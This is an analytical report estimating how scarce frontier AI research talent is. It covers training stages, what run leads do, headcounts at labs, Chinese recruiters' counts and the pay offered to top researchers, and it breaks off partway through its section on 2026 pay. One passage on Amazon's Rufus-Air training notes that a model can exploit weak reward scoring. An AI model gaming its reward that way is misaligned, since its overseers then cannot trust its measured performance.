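# Estimating How Scarce Frontier AI Research Talent Is

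## What it means for frontier AI researchers to be scarce

Frontier AI researchers design and train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most work for a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such companies are usually called frontier labs, meaning organisations that train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, described the best of these researchers as in extraordinarily short supply and reported that competition for them in 2025 pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

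It is hard to tell from pay alone how scarce frontier AI researchers are, or what exactly is in short supply. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of compute, meaning the chips and chip-time available for experiments, training and serving models. Few organisations own that much, so few people have had the chance to do the work. From outside, a shortage of compute can therefore look like a shortage of people. Telling the two apart requires some idea of what the researchers do.

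### The stages of a training effort

Frontier labs publish very little about how they train their models. The fullest accounts come from open projects somewhat behind them. For example, *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six language models, with their data, code and training logs. The largest has 375 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. The sequence of training stages is probably much the same at a frontier lab, though the scale is different.

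The main training run costs too much to do twice, so researchers first test the choices they are unsure of on small models and extrapolate. The K2 Team, for instance, had planned to adjust its flagship model after every 67 million tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), close to the figure the Chinese lab DeepSeek had used. It tried scaled-down versions of that figure on three small models, and then tried roughly half as much. Halving cut the error on training text by 2.7 to 5.1 percent. On text kept aside for checking, two of the models improved by 1.1 and 0.4 percent and the third got very slightly worse. Somebody had to judge whether this evidence was good enough, and the team halved the figure for the flagship. Work of this kind uses a great many chips. Most of what labs spend on compute goes to experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch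 AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

At the same time, staff prepare the training data. They gather text, filter it, and increasingly get other models to write it; the K2 Team's pipelines produced about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Intuition is a poor guide to which data will help. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's long account of training one small open model, points out that scientific papers can make small models worse, even though they seem like ideal training data. Hugging Face still ranks careful choice of data well above clever model design.

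The next step is pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. The K2 flagship trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on another 1.9 trillion of more carefully chosen material, from which it learned to handle long documents, among other things. A run can also go badly wrong during pretraining. The K2 Team had to rewind the flagship 40 times to a copy saved before the latest one and repeat the training from there.

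Reinforcement-learning (RL) training comes next. The model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model according to the scores. The K2 Team trained five specialists this way, in fields such as search and tool use, and merged them into one model. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach at Amazon, where the team took a public base model through eight stages in a row, the first by imitation of worked examples and the rest by RL. Each stage changes the same parameters, so it can undo earlier gains. The team mostly put the stages whose scoring was hardest to exploit first, so that the model spent less time under scoring it could exploit. Throughout training, researchers also evaluate the model by testing it on tasks with known answers, and they use the results to revise the data and the later stages.

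Much of this work is easy to divide among research staff, meaning the research scientists, research engineers and similar technical employees who build and improve models. Each of Amazon's eight stages had one or two leads, while colleagues wrote the puzzles and the programs that check them, or built the sealed-off environment in which the model runs code. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open models at the research institute Ai2, argues in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* that a lab can easily add people to data collection and evaluation. Smaller projects depend on fewer people. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Nakamura, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) credits 17 people under eleven headings, from infrastructure to project management. Takashi Kodama appears under all ten technical headings, and Yusuke Oda appears under seven of those as well as under advising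 and project management. The number of people named on a paper is therefore a poor guide to how many of them could run the project again.

### What a run lead decides

A run lead is someone who can take charge of a frontier-scale pretraining or RL effort, from making the design choices to rescuing a failing run. The lead is responsible for the recipe, the mostly unpublished set of choices about data, model design and training that makes a run succeed.

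Vlad Feinberg, who leads an area of pretraining at Google DeepMind, gave a stricter definition of a recipe in The Peterman Post's interview *Google DeepMind Pre-Training Lead*. He described it as a function that takes an amount of computation and returns a training routine. It becomes useful when it comes with a rule that predicts how good the resulting model will be. The prediction matters because each big run uses more computation than any the team has attempted before, so the team can't test the routine at full size first, and a method that works on small models can fail on a large one. Unexpected problems can waste a lot of computation even at modest scale. Hugging Face, for example, restarted a run after 1 trillion tokens.

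The lead's main job is therefore to choose, under uncertainty, what goes into the run. Feinberg calls this skill research taste, an intuition for how likely an untested idea is to work, weighed against the time needed to find out. At Amazon, technical lead Tuo Zhao designed the sequence of stages and decided which ideas to test and which to carry forward within a fixed compute budget. He and three others made the major technical decisions together. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks no lab can add people to this part of the work, because teams can grow only where their choices don't interact, and the final decisions on data and model design interact with nearly everything.

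The other duty is rescuing failing runs, and the *K2-Horizon* logs give an unusually clear example. Near step 199,555 of the flagship's first phase, the error jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from the last saved copy, but the run kept failing at almost the same place until they rewound it to step 196,000. Trouble reappeared later, and the run restarted more than forty times from a single saved copy before another, deeper rewind fixed it. The team had deliberately built no guard against such loops into its monitoring software. Repeated failure is the signal for an engineer to step in and judge how far to rewind to get past the problem without paying to repeat more training than necessary.

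Perhaps very few people lead training runs at any one time. Feinberg recalls about five people taking turns to keep the training of Google's Flash 2.0 model going for 40 days, in shifts split between Paris and Mountain View. But that count leaves out anyone else who could have done the job. Nearly all the testimony also comes from people who lead runs, and they have some reason to describe the work as difficult. The forty restarts are better evidence because anyone can inspect the logs.

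### Four things "scarce" can mean

Someone who calls these researchers scarce may mean that few people have the skill, that their pay is high, that a post takes long to fill, or that work would stop without them. None of the four implies the others. Imagine a lab with four employees:

- A programmer writes code for an unusual chip. Perhaps thirty people in the world can do it, but only this lab uses the chip and it needs only one of them. Applicants are plentiful, the salary is ordinary, and the lab could switch to standard chips if it had to.
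- A manager shares out the lab's chips among experiments. Hundreds of people could do the job, and a deputy could take over tomorrow. But a slightly better division saves millions, so the lab pays a fortune for someone slightly better.
- An analyst needs a security clearance that takes nine months to arrive. Plenty of people qualify, at ordinary pay, and colleagues cover the work in the meantime.
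- An administrator looks after the storage system on which every run depends. Training halts on the night she leaves. Any competent replacement, at an ordinary salary, has it going again within the week.

A chokepoint is an input whose withdrawal would stop or greatly slow frontier work and that can't be replaced soon. None of these four people meets that definition. The administrator is too easy to replace, and the lab can manage for nine months without the analyst. High pay is not part of the definition, and rarity of skill matters only to the extent that it delays a replacement.

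The natural measure of "soon" is replacement time, which is how long an organisation needs to restore its rate of progress after losing a person or team. This differs from the time it takes to fill the vacancy. A successor may sign within a month and then need half a year to learn the lab's recipe, or a deputy may step up so that progress never slows, even though the post stays empty. Replacement time also depends on how many people leave at once. If one of the five people on the Flash 2.0 rotation had quit, the other four would presumably have covered the work on even less sleep. If all five had left in the second week, multiplying the effect of one departure by five would have given a very poor estimate of the effect.

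### Three explanations for the same facts

High pay and a small number of proven run leads are consistent with at least three hypotheses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, touched on all three in a television interview that Ma (2025) covered for Fortune in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*.

One hypothesis is that the ability itself is rare. Altman said the companies making the largest offers hope that a "medium-sized handful of people" can find the remaining ideas on the way to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. If that is right, most good scientists never acquire research taste, however many chips they get to practise on. The same few people should then be behind successes at different labs, and a well-funded newcomer without any of them should struggle.

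A rival hypothesis is that many people have the ability but few can get the experience, because few organisations own enough compute to provide it. Altman leaned towards this view when he guessed that tens or even hundreds of thousands of people are capable of the work, and that some companies were chasing "a few shiny names". Meta had been bidding for his staff, so he had a motive to play down the importance of those names. Hugging Face says that teams learn to train models by doing it, and that a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that trains a model every year. It also thinks two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Feinberg told The Peterman Post that a colleague who moved over from Google's search business is now responsible for much of his team's work on making the Flash models cheap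 to run.

That evidence is only suggestive. Llama 3 is an old model with a published description, and Lambert estimates in Interconnects that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. One successful transfer from within Google shows that engineers from outside the field's inner circle can succeed, but not how many would. A better test is whether the number of run leads grows, after a delay of a few runs, with the number of organisations that own large amounts of compute.

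The remaining hypothesis concerns pay alone. Ma quotes Altman connecting researchers' pay with how much companies spend on compute. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute and a hundred people decide how to use it, so that each directs $100 million. Someone who wastes 5 percent less of that money than the next candidate is worth $5 million a year more to the lab, even if the next candidate is competent and available immediately. Pay would then reflect the size of the compute budget and be a poor guide to how many people could do the job. It should rise and fall with compute per researcher even while the pool of people stays the same.

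These hypotheses are very likely all partly true, but they have different implications for what would happen if more organisations obtained frontier-scale compute. If ability is scarce, run leads would remain few and their pay would rise. If experience is scarce, new leads would appear within a few training cycles, which would mean that the bottleneck had been compute rather than talent. The hypothesis about pay doesn't imply anything about the number of leads, but if it is true, a record salary can't settle the question.

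### Who needs the answer, and the order of work

Whether talent or experience is scarce matters most directly to employers. A lab will match any offer to keep the people who lead its training runs if it believes they are irreplaceable, but if it believes the shortage is of experience, it would do better to put deputies on the next run so they can learn.

Governments need an estimate of how scarce these researchers are when they compare national strength. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two prominent Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, and concludes that ingenuity probably can't make up a gap of that size. If so, a government that counts star researchers is measuring the less important input. But if ability is truly rare, visas and recruitment deserve attention as well as chips.

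The estimate also helps in judging how much bargaining power researchers have over companies and governments. Curi describes researchers as already using this power. Replacement time is the most relevant figure here, because a company can withstand a threat from researchers it could replace in two months, however much it pays them.

The first step in estimating scarcity is to count the people who do each part of the job and the smaller number who could lead it. The next steps are to collect pay figures and work out what they imply, and then to track researchers' moves between employers and countries. After that, the speed at which newcomers and rivals reproduce frontier results is compared, because quick copying by people who had never done it before is evidence against the ability being rare. The hardest step is next, which is to separate the effect of talent from that of compute. The remaining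 steps are to project how fast the supply of run leads can grow, and finally to check the estimate against real departures and threats to leave, which are the closest thing to an experiment available.

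## Count the people who do the work and those who can lead it

Published counts of AI workers range from nearly 28 million in the United States to about 200 in China. The gap comes mostly from who is counted, not from differences between the two countries. The larger number covers everyone in a set of occupations connected with AI, while the smaller is one recruiter's figure for the people who can lead a large pretraining run. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that has published both a very wide count and a much narrower one, notes that the estimate depends on how "AI job" is defined. It therefore helps to start with a wide definition and narrow it gradually, checking at each step who drops out and how large the error could be.

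### Everyone who develops AI in the United States

In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a study for CSET, Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI in March 2026, or about 0.3 percent of all workers. They counted people who contribute directly to designing, training, adjusting or deploying AI models, or to building the software around them. This includes analysts who help a data-science team build an AI product, and can include project managers on such products. It excludes analysts who build dashboards and know a little machine learning.

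No register lists these people, so Rathinam and Kinoshita used job advertisements. Experts read 1,023 of them and marked 230 as AI development. The team then wrote more than 60 rules, some based on key phrases and others on a language model's answer to a question, and used them to give rough labels to another 50,000 advertisements. They trained a classifier on these labels to separate AI development advertisements from the rest. They ran it on nearly 485 million US advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026, and it classified 1.6 million as AI development.

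The last step uses the advertisements to estimate how many people work in AI development. For each occupation, the method multiplies the number of people employed by the share of advertisements that concern AI development, then adds up the results. Over the whole period, that share was 52 percent for data scientists and 94 percent for machine-learning engineers. At those rates, the total includes about half of all working data scientists and nearly all machine-learning engineers.

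Both halves of the calculation could be quite inaccurate. Rathinam and Kinoshita tested the classifier on 108 hand-labelled advertisements, 45 of them for AI development. It found 43 of the 45 and wrongly picked out 7 of the other 63, so 14 percent of its hits were mistakes. But AI jobs made up over 40 percent of the test and well under 1 percent of the real data, and false alarms make up a much larger share of hits when the target is rare. The classifier must do better on ordinary advertisements than it did in the test, because at the test's error rate it would have picked out more than 50 million. Even so, if it wrongly picked out one ordinary advertisement in a thousand, these mistakes would make up about 30 percent of the 1.6 million.

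The other half rests on the assumption that AI's share of job advertisements in an occupation matches its share of jobs. Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI roles. The assumption probably makes the estimate too high, because advertisements reflect hiring, and where AI work is growing faster than the rest of an occupation, it makes up a larger share of advertisements than of existing jobs.

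The definition affects the count far more than these errors do. CSET's older method counted whole occupations, which gives the figure of nearly 28 million on the same data. The newer count is much more useful for planning courses or training policy, but it is of little use for estimating frontier research talent. Its most common occupations are data scientist and data engineer, and most of the people in it have probably never worked on a frontier model.

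### Employees of the frontier labs

Anthropic is the best documented of the frontier labs because it had to describe its business to the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It submitted its *Form S-1* (2026), the standard registration document, in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports the headcount from that filing as about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, compared with roughly 940 at the end of 2024.

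*Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the average cost of an employee in the third quarter at $106,920 a month. Dividing the quarter's $1.7 billion by three months at that rate also gives 5,300 people. The match is suspiciously exact because $1.7 billion is rounded. Kabir most likely calculated the monthly cost using the headcount in the filing, in which case the two articles are really one source.

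The filing is probably accurate, but a headcount from a company growing this fast goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's staff grew by an average of more than 8 percent a month over those 21 months. At that rate, a figure six months old is about 40 percent too low. Comparisons between labs should therefore use headcounts from the same date.

Headcount figures for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are less reliable. Most come from press reports or from market-research firms that don't publish their methods. The figures often conflict, but they are in the thousands for each company, which is precise enough for a rough estimate. Online tables that sort the world's researchers into tiers of talent often have no source and are best ignored.

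A payroll also includes salespeople, lawyers and accountants. The share of Anthropic's employees in technical teams had fallen from 61 to 56 percent, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构* (2026), a Chinese news summary of *How employment is changing at Anthropic* by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026). Applied to 5,300 employees, 56 percent gives about 3,000 technical staff. The number of research staff is smaller, since technical teams presumably include people who build products or look after security.

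Juniors make up only 14 percent of the technical staff, so excluding them still leaves more than 2,500 people. Anthropic has plenty of experienced engineers, but most have never led a training run.

Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of how much work a lab can do. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. They describe human attention as the bottleneck and report that hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy relative to technical expertise. If they are right, the number of people now affects how many decisions a lab can check properly more than how much code it can write.

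### Research staff at ten companies

Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical workers, has tried to count research staff directly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that Zeki follows 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies, using public information from August 2026. The group includes research scientists and engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff". Zeki leaves out managers, executives, interns, non-technical staff and anyone in a customer-facing role.

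That is about 2,100 people per company, which is plausible given Anthropic's 3,000 technical employees. Even if all 20,900 worked in the United States, which they don't, they would make up only 4 percent of the AI developers in CSET's data.

Zeki's number could be too low or too high. Nolan warns that it may be too low because some people in these roles leave little public trace. But OpenAI and Anthropic give the title "member of technical staff" to engineers of many kinds, including some who work on products, so the count probably includes people who do no research. Nolan also doesn't list the ten companies, and Zeki's data covers hiring at smaller developers such as Mistral AI and Sakana AI, so some of the 20,900 may work well behind the frontier.

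Zeki excludes managers and executives, which is the most serious problem with using it to count run leads. A person who runs pretraining at a large lab may well have a director's or vice-president's title, and would then be missing. Run leads therefore shouldn't be counted as a subset of Zeki's 20,900, which is best treated as an estimate of how many people do the work under someone else's direction.

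### Why author lists mislead

Technical reports name the people who built a particular model. Nobody appears to have combined the lists for the leading models into a reliable total, and adding them up would not produce one.

Author lists include many people who have never led a training run. One example comes from *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a September 2026 article about the scramble for AI talent by the business outlet 36Kr, carried by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Cheng Ye'an was a core contributor to GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese lab Zhipu. In 2026 he moved to Moonshot AI, and he is listed on the technical report for its K3 model. Industry insiders told 36Kr that his main contribution there was to later-stage training for coding agents, a strength of Zhipu's. He is clearly a valuable specialist, but being listed doesn't show that he could lead a whole run. Adding the Zhipu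 and Moonshot lists together would also count him twice.

Counting credits can also miss people who could lead a run, and this error is harder to see. Someone who led an unpublished run may not be listed in any report, and neither may someone who left before publication. A credit for one narrow task shows only what the person did on that project. On a large team, an engineer who could have led the run may have spent the year cleaning data because someone else was already leading it.

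Author lists also go out of date. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 authors named on the paper about AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, have since left the company. Nolan, citing the Financial Times, adds that DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other projects within a year. This makes little difference to a worldwide count, because people keep their skills when they change jobs, but relying on an old list could make an estimate of what one company can do today badly wrong.

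Contribution statements are more useful than the lists themselves. Amazon's Rufus-Air report, for example, distinguishes the leads of single stages from the four people who made the major technical decisions. A count based on such reports could include only the people in charge of a whole effort and match names across companies. It would still cover only the labs that publish contribution statements, and the leading American labs mostly don't.

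### China's 200 pretraining leads

The most quoted figure for run leads comes from York, a headhunter whom 36Kr interviewed for the same article, who said that only 200 people in all of China could lead large-scale pretraining. Similarly, a member of ByteDance's human-resources staff told 36Kr that when the company began a concentrated search for core researchers in 2024, the list it drew up had only a few hundred names.

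The two numbers measure different things. York's 200 counts people able to lead pretraining in 2026, but he didn't say how large a run has to be or how he arrived at the number. ByteDance's list, which was two years older, covered core researchers worth recruiting, whether or not they could lead anything, and presumably left out those who already worked at ByteDance. It may also have included some people who lead RL training but not pretraining, whom York's figure leaves out.

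Multiplying the number of firms by the number of top researchers in each gives a rough check on York's number. Allen, a partner at the recruitment company Bosi Talent, said in 凤凰网's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026), an article on departures from China's big technology companies, that few teams in the country can still invest steadily in pretraining. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) translates his number as about a dozen, though the Chinese phrase could equally mean ten or so. Another headhunter told 36Kr that each large company has 10 to 20 stars who earn more than 10 million yuan a year (about $1.4 million) and whose moves the whole industry notices. Twelve firms with 10 to 20 stars each would have 120 to 240 in total, a range that includes York's 200.

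The three numbers are weak confirmation because they all come from recruiters, who talk to the same companies and candidates and may be repeating what everyone in the trade says. Recruiters also benefit when clients believe that good candidates are rare. Some find candidates by reading author lists, so the errors in those lists may carry over into their estimates.

The larger weakness is that the figure of 10 to 20 stars per firm counts high earners. Allen said that many core staff at ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot now reach 10 million yuan in pay within three to five years of leaving university. They work on pretraining, later training stages or infrastructure, and few people that young can have led many large runs. Allen also said that late in 2025 one big company began offering triple salaries to the core staff of leading model developers, and a start-up responded by raising its own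 core staff's pay to around 10 million yuan. These raises increased the number of people earning that much within months, but did not make anyone better at leading a run.

Another problem with the multiplication is that the headhunter was describing large companies, and some of Allen's dozen are start-ups with much smaller teams. If half of the twelve had only five stars each, the total would fall to between 90 and 150, below York's 200.

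One employee of a large Chinese company told 36Kr that his firm had listed the ten most important people at a competitor and was trying to lure them all away. He gave ByteDance's model team, Seed, as an example. Ten fits the lower end of the range of 10 to 20 people per firm, but it is also a convenient length for a target list, so it may not reflect how many people matter.

York's figure of 200 people also looks high by a strict definition of a run lead. Across a dozen firms, it would mean about 17 leads each. About five people took turns keeping the training of Google's Flash 2.0 going, and if that is typical, a dozen Chinese firms would have around 60 people leading pretraining at any one time. York may have included people who lead one part of the work, such as data or infrastructure, or who led a large run in the past and have since moved on. A reasonable reading of the Chinese evidence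 is that between 60 and 240 people can lead large-scale pretraining, depending mostly on what "lead" means.

### Past runs limit the number of proven leads

Recruiters can count only people who have shown they can do the job, and almost the only way to show that is to have done it already. 36Kr describes a similar situation in China, where few companies can offer experience training models on ten thousand chips, and only a few people at each become what it calls a training commander.

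This puts a ceiling on any count. Suppose the world has seen *n* runs above a certain size, and run *i* had *p*ᵢ lead posts. The number of people who have led at least one such run, *L*, can't be larger than the total number of posts:

*L* ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

The number of proven leads, *L*, is usually smaller than the total number of lead posts, because some people lead several runs. If the average lead has held *k* posts, then *L* is the total divided by *k*. For example, twenty runs with five posts each would produce 50 proven leads if each lead had held two posts on average. The result doesn't depend on how many people are able to lead, as long as there are enough to fill the posts.

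For example, twelve people have walked on the Moon because there were six landings and two astronauts went down to the surface each time, not because only twelve people were capable of it.

Very few people could get experience leading a pretraining run a few years ago. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, reported that OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic 300 in late 2023. If each company carried out one major pretraining run that year with five lead posts, at most ten of those 1,070 employees could have led one, however talented they all were. Anyone who wanted several years' experience of leading runs by 2026 had to hold one of very few jobs in 2023.

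The result also depends on how big a run has to be to count. 36Kr describes Liu Yu, a former research director at the Chinese company SenseTime, who in 2024 had taken a project from data processing through training to a finished product and had directed more than 4,000 GPUs, the chips used for training. At that time, 36Kr notes, even people who had trained on a thousand chips were scarce. Now the experience that matters is training on ten thousand. Liu's work in 2024 would not meet that standard, though he presumably knows at least as much as he did then. If the threshold were high enough, only one run in the world would count, and the only proven leads would be the people who led it. Part of the scarcity of run leads therefore comes from the definition.

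The count misses some capable people even at a lab with plenty of chips. A ByteDance employee told 36Kr that Seed keeps two teams of similar ability in each of its most important research areas, so that one can take over if a rival hires the other away. He is only one source, and he may have exaggerated how easily the company could cope with such a loss. If he is right, though, ByteDance has people ready to lead who would not appear in a list of those who led its main models.

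A senior title can cause the opposite mistake. Zhu Wenjia led Seed before ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google DeepMind. According to 36Kr, Zhu was an experienced engineer who had worked mostly on search, advertising and recommendation and had not trained a large model when he took over. A count based on organisation charts would have included him as soon as he was appointed.

### A range for the American labs

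No recruiter seems to have published a figure like York's for the United States. The quickest way to get one is to apply the method used for China. Between four and eight American companies train models at or near frontier scale, depending on how strictly one defines it. If each has 10 to 20 star researchers, as the large Chinese firms are said to, the total is between 40 and 160. This estimate has all the problems of the Chinese one. American labs are also larger and pay differently, so there is no particular reason to expect each to have the same number of stars.

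Counting posts is better because it makes each assumption visible, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it. The table below gives a low and a high value for each assumption. "American" refers to the lab's ownership, so the count includes Google DeepMind's staff in London.

| Assumption | Low | High | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs training at or near frontier scale | 4 | 8 | Low: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. High: also Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business |
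| Major efforts at each lab at one time | 2 | 3 | One pretraining and one RL effort; in the high case, a second pretraining effort for another model |
| Lead posts in each effort | 3 | 5 | Four people took the major decisions at Amazon, and about five shared the Flash 2.0 rotation |
| Different people who have held each post so far | 1.5 | 2.5 | A guess, allowing for turnover between generations of models |

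Multiplying the low values gives 4 × 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 36 people, and multiplying the high values gives 8 × 3 × 5 × 2.5 = 300. The geometric mean of these two estimates is about 100.

All four assumptions are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest at once. If they vary independently, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between its limits on a logarithmic scale, there is a 90% chance that the total is between about 60 and 175. I don't put much weight on this narrower range, because the assumptions probably don't vary independently.

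Someone who defines a lead's role broadly will count more posts and more efforts. The estimate is about 100, but it could be as low as 36 or as high as 300.

The number of people who have held each post is the weakest assumption. Some leads stay through several generations of models, which lowers the number, while others leave and are replaced, which raises it. People who have held posts at more than one lab should also be counted only once. Nolan reports that Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI in June 2026, so he could be counted twice if he takes up a similar post there.

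Former leads at new companies don't need a separate line in the table, because the posts they used to hold already cover them. There also don't seem to be many. Machine-written forecasts from FutureSearch include counts of people at new labs who had held verifiable senior positions at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The counts are two at Safe Superintelligence, five to nine at Thinking Machines Lab, four at Discovery Loop, at least two at Reflection AI and four or five at Ineffable Intelligence. That is roughly 20 people, and seniority doesn't show that someone has led a run. Reflection AI has about 320 employees, so a new lab's size is a poor guide to how many such people it has.

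These forecasts need checking by hand. FutureSearch lists Wojciech Czarnecki as a co-founder of Ineffable Intelligence, but Nolan lists him as chief technology officer of Fundamental. The groups are so small that one such mistake changes a company's total by a fifth or more.

The American range also isn't directly comparable with York's 200, because it includes people who lead RL training. If we count only pretraining, at one or two efforts per lab, the range falls to between 18 and 200. York was probably using a lower threshold, since otherwise these figures would mean that China has at least as many pretraining leads as the United States. Chinese labs generally have much less compute, so a run that counts as large in China may be much smaller than the biggest American runs.

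All these figures are for people who have already led a run or who recruiters believe could lead one. The number who could lead one if given the compute is much less certain. If one in a hundred of Zeki's 20,900 research staff could learn to lead within a run or two, there would be about 200 more candidates. If one in ten could, there would be about 2,000. Sam Altman's guess of tens or hundreds of thousands is far higher still. We can't tell from headcounts which of these is right, because most of these people have never had the chance to try.

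## Collect pay figures and work out what they imply

Pay looks like better evidence of scarcity than a count of the people who could lead a frontier training run, because employers know the candidates and spend their own money on them. But published pay figures can measure very different things, such as a company's costs, the current value of shares that employees received years ago, or an offer that somebody turned down. The first step is to sort the figures by what they measure and how easily they could be wrong.

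### How far to trust each kind of figure

The most reliable figures come from companies' filings with securities regulators. Auditors check the annual accounts. Quarterly figures are usually unaudited, but US law makes a company liable for false statements in a registration document. The average cost per employee that Kabir took from Anthropic's amended S-1 is about $1.28 million a year. Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, nearly six times as much as a year earlier. Most of the increase came from share-based pay, which EconoTimes reports rose by $1.9 billion, while cash pay rose by $510 million.

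Average pay across all staff limits how many very highly paid researchers a company can have, though it doesn't show how much they earn. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's pay bill is $6.8 billion a year. If each of its 5,300 employees costs at least $500,000, the remaining $4.15 billion or so could raise some 80 people to $50 million a year. Anthropic therefore can't be spending that much on each of hundreds of researchers. This limit applies only to the cost recorded in the accounts, however. US accounting rules generally value shares on the day the company grants them, so a grant made when Anthropic's shares were cheap adds little to the recorded cost, even if it is now worth far more.

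Employees' share wealth gives much larger figures than other measures of pay, but it is a much worse measure. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, put employees' combined holdings at $232 billion when the company went public in November 2026, or about $44 million each. At least 400 early hires held $100 million or more. If the total includes the seven founders, whose stakes were worth about $19.9 billion each, the average is misleading, because everyone else would average about $17.5 million. These fortunes also depend mainly on when someone joined, so an office manager hired in 2021 may well be richer than a brilliant researcher who arrived last spring.

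Sales of employees' shares are slightly better evidence because a buyer actually paid. Ning Mingliang discusses one such sale in *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (2026), an essay on AI pay published by the Chinese business site Huxiu. In October 2025, more than 600 OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares, and 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. But OpenAI negotiated the price privately with selected buyers, and the sellers were again the longest-serving employees.

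Posted salaries are easy to collect because several US states, including California and New York, require employers to put a pay range in job advertisements. These ranges are useful for ordinary posts but nearly useless for top researchers, because they usually leave out shares, which make up most of their pay.

Reported offers and recruiters' claims are the least reliable sources of pay figures. The people who make offers public usually have a stake in how large they sound, and recruiters often earn a percentage of the pay they negotiate. Ning repeats claims that the retailer JD.com offered a new graduate 8 million yuan and that Nvidia offered another about 2.9 million, but warns that neither company has confirmed them. Such figures can show roughly what people in the industry believe about pay.

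### Meta's offers in 2025

The most famous pay figure in AI is the $100 million that Meta was said to be offering OpenAI's researchers in 2025. On a podcast that June, Sam Altman described signing bonuses of $100 million and yearly pay of more than that, and said none of OpenAI's best people had accepted (Nolan, 2025, *Meta's $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff*).

Others described the offers differently. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published a few weeks later, put them at more than $100 million in total pay for the first year and cited a WIRED report of up to $300 million over four years. Ning writes that Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the number combined several kinds of pay, while Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the offers were real. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could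 be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley* (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as calling many of the numbers inaccurate, though he acknowledged "an absolute premium for the best and most talented people".

The difference greatly affects an estimate, because Altman's version comes to more than $500 million over four years and WIRED's to at most $300 million, or $75 million a year. A single offer could have produced most of the other descriptions. If Meta proposed $110 million in the first year and $190 million over the next three, one person could fairly describe the offer as $300 million, another as $110 million for the first year, and a third, hearing it second-hand, might call the first payment a signing bonus. None of the speakers was neutral. Altman wanted to keep his staff, and Zuckerberg had to face existing employees who were earning far less.

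The evidence about offers that people accepted is better. The Inquirer cites a Bloomberg report that an engineer who had led Apple's AI models team joined Meta on a contract worth $200 million over several years. If the term was four years, that is $50 million a year. Seven of the first 11 recruits Meta named had worked at OpenAI. According to Axios, Altman then told his staff that Meta had hired "a few great people" but had gone far down its list. Most offers were much smaller than the Apple engineer's. An investor who had spoken to several of Zuckerberg's targets told Fortune that the minimum was $2 million a year.

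An accepted offer shows that the company thought the person was worth at least that much. A refusal shows less, because the candidate may have valuable shares to lose by leaving, or may like the present job. Even an accepted total can overstate what the company ends up paying. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta after a year, having reportedly been recruited for more than $1 billion. If the package was spread over several years, Meta probably never paid most of it. About $50 million a year is therefore the best figure for a star at a very rich American company in 2025, and $75 million a year is a reasonable upper limit for the offers.

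### Pay in China and the United States in 2026

The 2026 figures are fuller for China because 36Kr's reporters asked about pay at every level, from stars to interns. The table combines their findings, which 华尔街见闻 carried, and converts them to dollars at about 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

| Level in China | Pay in yuan | Pay in dollars | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | over 100 million a year | over $14 million | A few in each company's model team |
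| Researchers known across the industry | over 10 million a year | over $1.4 million | 10 to 20 at each large company |
| The most sought-after graduates | 5 million or more a year | $700,000 or more | Several dozen at each company |
| Ordinary model researchers | 2 to 3 million a year | $280,000 to $420,000 | The largest group |
| Doctoral interns in core areas | 5,000 to 6,000 a day | $700 to $830 a day | Not stated |

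Recruiters' figures from November 2026 fit the second row. Allen, the recruiter at Bosi Talent, recalled in 凤凰网's article that 4 million yuan a year was once a high salary for a core post at a model developer. Now, he said, if a company won't offer a key DeepSeek researcher 20 million yuan, another company will. ChinaTechNews gives the 20 million yuan as $2.78 million.

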